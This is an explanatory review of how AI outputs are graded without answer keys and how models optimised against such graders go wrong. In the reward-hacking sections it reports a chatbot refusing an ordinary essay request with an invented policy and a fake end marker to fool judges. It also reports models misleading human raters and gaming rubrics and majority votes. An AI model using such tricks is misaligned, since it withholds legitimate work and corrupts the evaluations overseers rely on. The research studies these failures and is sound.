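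The score also applies to the question as a whole, so in the sotorasib example the right answer and the wrong one get the same warning. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It doesn't address misconceptions learned in training or systematic errors of reasoning.

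### A second model's surprise

A different model may expose an error that the first one repeats every time. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a model that says the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model reads the question and the answer, and a program records the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. If the answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>T</sub>, its surprise, called cross-model perplexity, is

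exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ ln *p*<sub>t</sub>).

Gorbett and Jana measured a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model gives to the answer's tokens. A high value suggests an error. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If the second probability were 0.98, it would be 1.4. The check takes little compute because the second model only has to read the answer. Gorbett and Jana also measured the second model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

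The experiments covered seven small models from five families, each with at most 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, TriviaQA (with and without a supporting passage) and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. The next table compares more methods, using only pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

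| Method (AUROC) | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model's answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

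Asking a second model to judge whether an answer is correct, the usual way to grade without a reference, did little better than chance. The models tested were small, and stronger ones may do better. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked best on three of the four tests, though it took more computation. This method did especially well on GSM8K, probably because two wrong calculations rarely end in the same number.

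On MMLU, the checking model did not have to be much stronger than the model it checked. The surprise measure worked about as well with a 6-point accuracy gap as with a 47-point gap, and the best results came from models of the same size but different families. On TriviaQA, a stronger checker helped, with an AUROC of 0.78 for large gaps and 0.59 for small ones. A trivia answer is hard to check without knowing the fact, and models of similar ability may lack the same facts.

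Models of the same size can still differ in ability. One of the best results on MMLU, an AUROC of 0.90, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, but Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%. The checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked in every pair, so the study doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one this way.

The method also fails when both models make the same mistake. In one pairing on MMLU, the second model's surprise was nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as on average in all other cases, including when both were wrong. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge.

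### Answers that have to fit together

Some errors show up only when a model answers several related questions. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. If the questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … satisfy a relation *P*, then the true answers must satisfy a relation *Q*. When a model's answers violate *Q*, at least one is wrong, although the test can't show which.

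One consistency test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, so no human can say what score a position should get. Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The test changed positions in ways that should leave the score the same, apart from small shifts after a recommended move.

| Change to the position | Score moves by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
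|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more of them than random sampling.

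The same approach exposed errors in language models of the time. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

This kind of check can catch an error that a model repeats every time, as long as the error conflicts with another of its answers. But passing is weak evidence of correctness, because a chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four tests in the table. The check also requires a relation that the true answers must satisfy, which is easy to find for chess positions and probabilities but much harder for a medical diagnosis or legal advice.

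### When graders make the same mistakes

Using several graders catches more errors than using one only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each accept 20% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. One wrong answer in 125 passes (0.2³) if their errors are independent, but one in 5 passes if their errors are identical, in which case paying for the other two graders catches no additional errors.

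Even a modest overlap in graders' errors removes most of the benefit of requiring them to agree. Suppose three graders share a misconception that makes them all accept one in ten wrong answers, and each independently accepts one in nine of the rest. Each grader then accepts 20% of wrong answers, and all three accept about one in ten. Adding more graders with the same misconception would never bring that figure below one in ten. Testing each grader separately cannot reveal the overlap, and statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement have to make some assumption about it.

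Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group (33% if choosing at random) and 42% of the time in the larger (13% if choosing at random). Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because question writers include wrong options that look right. But the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

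Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader accepted mistakes that the other models shared with it, as graders do when they write their own references, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether graders favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so they measured similarity as

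(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is the rate for two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with five options would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, their similarity is 0.6. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

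Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged that Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but a developer who picks a different model as grader has not necessarily picked an independent one. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

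Newer graders show the same overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on texts, such as essays and chatbot replies, that people had already rated. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 96.0% of the language models' 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, given how often each grader gives that wrong answer on comparable items. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

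Some of these "errors" may be reasonable judgements. Where several people had rated the material, most of Jev's confident errors were on items they disagreed about. The graders may also have lacked conventions that the human raters knew. But graders also repeated errors on items with unanimous human ratings, and disagreement among raters can't explain those errors.

As the overlap would suggest, taking the median verdict of four graders was never clearly better than using the best one alone. GauntletScore, a fact-checker that combines three models, had also only matched the best single model.

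### Models that grade their own answers

The grader most similar to a model is the model itself. A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may simply be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations for 20 models:

1. Each model responded to 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead.
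2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
3. Each model chose between its own response and an equal one from another model. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own response both times.
4. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which is how often the model picked a given response both times when the two equal responses came from other models.

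| Model | Picked its own response | Baseline | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no significant bias. Seven of the 20 were poor at picking the better of two clearly unequal responses, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two showed no significant bias. Models that wrote better responses were not reliably less biased.

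The main weakness is how the method defines equal quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same response differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the cut-off for calling two responses equal. In deliberately close cases, human experts agreed with the method about which pairs were equal 80% of the time. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a real difference in quality that the two scoring models missed.

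Self-preference has at least two plausible causes. A model grading its own answers may share their mistakes, as similar models do. It may also give higher marks to text that is predictable to it, and its own writing is very predictable (Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that changing the style of the responses or the data used in a grader's later training can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had four of the biased models compare responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

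### Guesses and misconceptions

Checking for agreement is worst at catching misconceptions and best at catching guesses and unreliably recalled facts, because those answers change from one attempt or one model to the next.

| Error | Repeated answers | A different model | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess at an obscure person's birthplace | Usually exposed | Usually exposed | Sometimes exposed |
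| A false belief that only one model holds | Hidden | Exposed if the other model knows the fact | Exposed if it conflicts with another answer |
| A misconception that both models share | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed if it conflicts with another answer |

The mix of errors changes as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a large share of models' errors were arbitrary, which is why semantic entropy worked so well. If better models guess less, and their remaining mistakes are as alike as Goel and colleagues found, a growing share of errors will be ones that every available grader accepts.

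## What happens when models are optimised against a grader without an answer key

Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy on ordinary outputs, before developers use its scores to pick the best of many outputs or to train a model. Both uses favour outputs that the grader overrates, so a grader that rarely errs on ordinary outputs can err on most of the ones that reach users.

Suppose a grader scores 99% of answers fairly, but gives full marks to the 1% that falsely claim to have double-checked the result. If a developer generates 100 answers to a hard question, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one makes the false claim. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, and honest answers rarely get full marks on that question, they will usually keep one with the false claim whenever there is one. Training against the grader can do more damage than selection because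 it also makes the false claim more common.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple model of a judge's score:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A grader without an answer key may have a bias, such as giving extra marks to long answers or to answers that praise themselves. Training can then raise the score through this bias while true quality stays the same or falls, which is called reward hacking.

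### The highest-scoring output

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a score without a reference is itself a kind of writing system. Such a score is a function *M*(*x*, *y*) of the input *x* and the output *y*. A translation system also assigns scores to possible outputs and searches for a high one. The score therefore defines its own best output,

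*ŷ* = argmax over *y* of *M*(*x*, *y*),

which means the *y* that makes *M*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible. No system can beat *ŷ* on this score, and a developer can search for it without a reference. A system that writes something better than *ŷ* can only match its score or lose marks.

Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs that scored highly on three such metrics. Prism-src is the average log-probability that a translation model gives to a translation, so they used that model to produce the translations. For QuestEval, which uses questions to check summaries, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most. For COMET-QE, a version of COMET that learns from human ratings and needs no reference, they took several translations from a strong system and kept the one with the highest score. From German into English, the translations chosen this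 way scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in an earlier competition.

High scores did not guarantee good translations. The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means he just has a bad hangover, but "Kater" can also mean a cat. The model behind Prism-src translated it as saying he has "only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6 (higher is better).

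Human writing often scored below the output of ordinary systems too. All but one of the German-to-English systems outscored the human translations on Prism-src, and nearly all the summarisation models outscored the human summaries on QuestEval. The problem was milder for COMET-QE, perhaps because its training included people's ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues tested whether each metric rewards similarity to the outputs it scores highest by using those outputs as references. A system's similarity to these references had an average correlation of 0.95 with its Prism-src score, 0.92 with its COMET-QE score and 0.88 with its QuestEval score.

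Deutsch and colleagues evaluated the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics, without human ratings, and the outputs often scored average or below. Such metrics may underrate good outputs that differ from the reference. The cat example is clearly an error, but a chosen example does not show how common such errors are.

Experiments found that these three scores grade by likeness, but the argument does not show that every score without a reference must do so. If *M* measured quality perfectly, *ŷ* would be a perfect output. A score can also give full marks to many different outputs, as a program does when it accepts every solution to a satisfiability problem.

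A biased score may still rank systems well. Ito and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues in which a translation model correctly ranked systems that were better than itself. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study found no harm to the rankings. Both claims can be true, since a bias may leave the order of ordinary systems unchanged and still give a developer something to exploit. Deutsch and colleagues advise using such scores to diagnose problems, not as targets.

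### Graders that run code or search

The argument depends on the grader and the writer having the same information. But a grader can run a program to check what it does, or search the web for facts the writer lacked. Such a grader doesn't have to judge an answer by how similar it is to what its own language model would have written.

A model optimised against these graders can still learn to exploit whatever they fail to check. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and none of the test lists contains the same number twice. A program that sorts the list but deletes duplicates will pass every test. Rewarding a model when a web search supports its claims could likewise favour popular claims over true ones.

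Exact checks at least block some easy ways to gain marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic search for ways to improve an AI agent exploited a judge's sensitivity to keywords, because using the right words was easier than doing the task precisely. The researchers also spent six rounds trying to improve a judge of code quality, using 54 collections of code that experts had labelled. Stricter definitions, limits on scores for known defects and step-by-step checks did not produce a breakthrough. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 percentage points, but only to 51.85%. The researchers recommend adding checks that a program can run using fixed rules.

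### Acting on a grader's complaints

A grader can also do damage when a system simply follows its advice. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers in response to a judge's complaints, then scored the revisions with a program. The main experiment used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The experiment covered 1,080 responses with 1,664 requirements.

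The judge without the necessary material saw different things in the three tasks:

- On IFEval, it saw only the response, not the instruction or a list of possible requirements.
- On questions from HaluEval, it saw the question and the answer but not the supporting facts.
- On arithmetic problems from GSM8K, it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

| After one round of revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
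|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model could still read the instruction while it revised. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. When given complaints from the judge that could not see the instruction, it fixed about as many (90) but broke 331. In 185 of those cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of other edits. Over three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

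In most real uses the judge sees the user's request, so hiding the whole instruction is a harsher test. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a judge that saw everything in the request except the checkable requirements, as if these were in a separate system policy. Acting on the judge's complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. The loss was 9 points when the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 and saw only the response.

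The results differed on the other two tasks. On HaluEval, the judge's complaints did about as much harm as telling the model to revise without giving a reason. On GSM8K, telling it to revise without a reason did the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rereading an instruction gives a model something to check its answer against, which a finished calculation does not.

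Showing the judge the full material was not always enough either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made many false complaints, and on IFEval its feedback was not clearly better than simply asking for a revision. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, improved scores on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points.

### Training on human approval

The models in these revision loops did not learn to exploit the judge, but models can learn to do so in training. The best-known test of this with human graders is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on an automatic reward that imitates human ratings.

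The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program, with the ability to run tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
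|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness, measured against a hidden answer key, barely changed after training. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests people wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

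Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the original study that made its training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge that this evidence is only partial, but consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions. The original study is still a useful description of how approval could diverge from correctness, but its figures are weak evidence about ordinary training.

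### Training on majority votes

Some researchers reward a model for agreement among its own answers, instead of using people or an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that gave it.

Training without an answer key worked surprisingly well at first. On two of three training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving.

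The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell, so the researchers only noticed the fall by testing the model on separate problems with known answers. When they read its outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. These outputs received the maximum reward because all 32 attempts at a problem agreed.

A smaller failure can begin with a single majority vote that picks the wrong answer. If 18 of a model's 32 attempts at a problem give the answer 12 and the other 14 give the correct answer, 15, training rewards the 18 wrong ones. The wrong answer becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong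 majorities are much more common on hard problems, so the method is least reliable on the problems where people would most want a substitute for an answer key. To counter this, it gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool.

Other experiments show similar failures:

- In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answers rose briefly during one training run, then collapsed to zero.
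- In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's attempts came to agree much faster when the reward was the majority vote than when it was the true answer.
- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated science questions and getting full marks.

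Wrong votes don't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verification, focusing on whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should partly cancel, while a habit of answering 0 pushes it the same way every time. Shafayat and colleagues also found that training can be protected by stopping it when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers.

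### Training on rubrics

Answers to open-ended tasks such as medical advice rarely match exactly, so there is no majority answer. Many developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric may name facts that should appear, but it is not a complete reference answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, three more capable models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

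On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The judge's most common error was giving credit for a criterion that was only half met, for example when an answer named a drug but left out a required warning about a side effect.

The stronger judge could not correct a weakness in the rubrics. On medical questions, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but without it they preferred the answers from before training 78.4% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it might be wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something. Less than 9% went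 to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern by grading answers with a second, stronger judge every 20 steps. On medical questions from outside the training set, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

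A partial remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. With half left out, the science score ended near 53% instead of 46%. That is still far below the peak, so stopping in time would have helped more, but the training score does not show when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checking models' scores. It would not reveal a faulty rubric, because the measurement itself uses the rubric.

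### When the second judge is fooled too

These studies detect reward hacking by checking whether a stronger judge's score falls. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this score rose while the answers became useless.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judge models to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained chatbots with the small judges and checked progress with gpt-oss-120b. When the judges did not reason, their scores reached or approached the maximum of 9 during training, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

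With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, and rose faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one chatbot refused, invented a policy against writing essays, added a line that seemed to mark the end of its response, and then praised the refusal. It used this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. gpt-oss-120b missed the trick even after the researchers added warnings about it.

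The trick also worked on another judge. On a popular creative writing test, GPT-4.1 gave the chatbot 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 85.2%. Newer judges may detect this trick, but a small model learned it without training directly against either of the judges it fooled.

Tests on ordinary answers had not predicted which judges would fail in this way. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the fake refusals (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reasoning judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, chatbots trained against them no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. A second judge is therefore a poor safeguard if the first one learned from it.

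### Gaming rewards that use a reference

Reward hacking can happen even when the grader has a reference. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation model trained on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The model learned to get high scores with barely readable summaries. Any reader could see that these summaries were bad, but a wrong answer with a persuasive argument is harder to detect.

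A key with one exact answer is much harder to game, because a wrong final answer gets no reward if the comparison works. That is why, in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training on true answers kept improving accuracy after training on votes had collapsed. But invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer still gets full marks. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws.

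Their own system, DeepSeekMath-V2, shows that training against a grader without references can succeed. They trained a model to write proofs that their verifier would score highly. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · quality of the self-assessment.

The second part penalised claims that a flawed proof was correct. As the writer improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on the writer's new proofs, whereas the judges and rubrics in the other experiments stayed fixed.

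Experts gave the system's contest proofs high marks, which rules out a collapse like the one under majority voting. But they marked only the final system's best proofs, so their marks do not show how often the verifier rewarded bad proofs during training.

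## Graders without answer keys in real use

An experimenter can hide an answer key from a grader and use it afterwards to score the grader's verdicts, but a company that runs a grader on its own products has no key and needs another way to tell whether the grader is right.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to review pull requests. By late 2025 it reviewed every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. It builds on the earlier critics trained on tampered code, which were designed for simpler tasks and weren't practical for everyday use.

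Most earlier attempts at automatic code review gave the model only the diff, which lists the changed lines, and perhaps a little surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a function return a time in minutes instead of seconds. The new lines may be correct, but another file that still expects seconds now has a bug. A reviewer with only the diff can't find that bug. It may also report that a safety check is missing when another file already performs it.

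OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to all the files in a project's repository and let it run code. The model then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Repository access lets a grader use evidence from other files, and running the program produces evidence that no file contains. The grader still has to guess what the developer intended.

The team accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments with a high value of

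*P*(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm does harm equal to another lost hour. A comment about a bug that would waste five hours is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. A comment about a flaw that would waste only half an hour is never worth making, because checking it takes as long as it saves, even if it is certain to be right.

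Trębacz and colleagues treat the grader used in training and the deployed reviewer as separate designs. False alarms in training don't take up developers' time, so they want the training grader to be more sensitive, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task.

### What an accepted comment shows

OpenAI used code authors' reactions in place of ground truth. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.

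Engineers probably judge comments on their own code better than hired raters do. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. But several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found after an hour's work that it was right. Some of the ignored comments were therefore probably correct, and an engineer may also make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, so the 52.7% is a rough indication of precision, the share of comments that are right.

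The acceptance rate of a code reviewer's comments doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer makes 100 comments and 53 of them identify real bugs. If the code had 60 bugs, the reviewer found 88% of them, and if it had 600, the reviewer found 9%. Authors would accept the same 53 comments in both cases, because they can only accept or reject comments the reviewer made.

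OpenAI tested how many bugs the reviewer finds, using problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing power. However, the test doesn't include any bugs that the earlier model overlooked. It also can't show whether new complaints are correct, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to check those.

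The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the reviewer may miss mistakes that the model made when writing. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on its own model's code. This is weak evidence, because a bug that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment and affects neither rate. In the test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer bugs in the agent's code than in human code.

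The most relevant sign of missed bugs is how often developers later have to repair code that passed review. OpenAI reports that these repairs have become less common, but gives no figure. Even a figure would leave out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. Trębacz warns that developers have started to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe, which makes them less likely to notice what the reviewer missed.

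### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool sells AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and student chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool checks the tools' responses with 21 graders, which the company calls evaluators. Each is a language model instructed to look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a response that breaks off in the middle. Analysts read the flagged responses and decide whether a product needs to change.

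Over six months, the graders failed 140,000 responses in 2.5 million evaluations, far too many for the analysts to read. Most of these flags were wrong. When a second model re-examined them, it confirmed only 6%.

When failures are rare, most of even an accurate grader's flags can be wrong. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a serious fault, and a grader catches every fault but also flags 1% of sound responses. Its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. In a million responses, it flags the 100 faulty ones and about 10,000 sound ones, so only about 1% of its flags are right. Since it already catches every fault, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for half its flags to be right.

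Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to bring it down:

- They ran a grader up to five times on each response and raised a flag only if every run failed it.
- They chose the best model for each job, often Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for structure and mathematics.
- They rewrote instructions so that a response failed only for a clear fault, or only for one that dominated the response.

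The old instructions on excessive praise, for instance, required the grader to fail any response with three or more phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work. Under the new instructions, the grader can't fail a response for the number of phrases alone.

Failing a response only when every run fails it reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. If a grader wrongly fails a sound response 10% of the time, and its runs are independent, five runs will all fail that response only once in 100,000 times. But if the grader catches a real fault 90% of the time, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. MagicSchool puts split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues say this rule would be unsuitable for a system that has to block harmful messages as they are sent. The company uses a separate moderation system for that.

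They compared the old and new versions on 2,482 invented test cases, and reviewed the flags to see which were right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The number of correct flags rose although the cases were the same, so either the old graders missed at least 19 real failures or the review of their flags wrongly dismissed some. That review relied partly on fixed rules, while people checked all 88 of the later flags. The two percentages therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is much too large to be explained by the difference in review.

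Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for responses that were malformed or cut short, which a reader can usually see from the response alone. The grader for factual accuracy flagged only one of the 2,482 cases. Nobody had labelled the cases in advance, so it is unclear whether the rest were free of false claims or the grader missed some.

### Catching the worst failures

A grader can raise fewer false alarms by flagging almost nothing. To guard against this, the team assembled 570 invented responses with severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader. People confirmed that each one was an unambiguous example of the fault. The new graders caught all 570. The old graders had caught most of them, but the old grader for mathematical errors had caught only 73% of its examples.

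For severe failures, the team knew the right grade because it had designed the cases to fail. This planted-error method shows that the graders still react to obvious faults. But the sets are small, and a perfect 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The four graders in the most critical category also had to catch every severe case to be chosen, so their perfect score was guaranteed. The set doesn't test moderate failures, which the grader is often supposed to let through under the new instructions.

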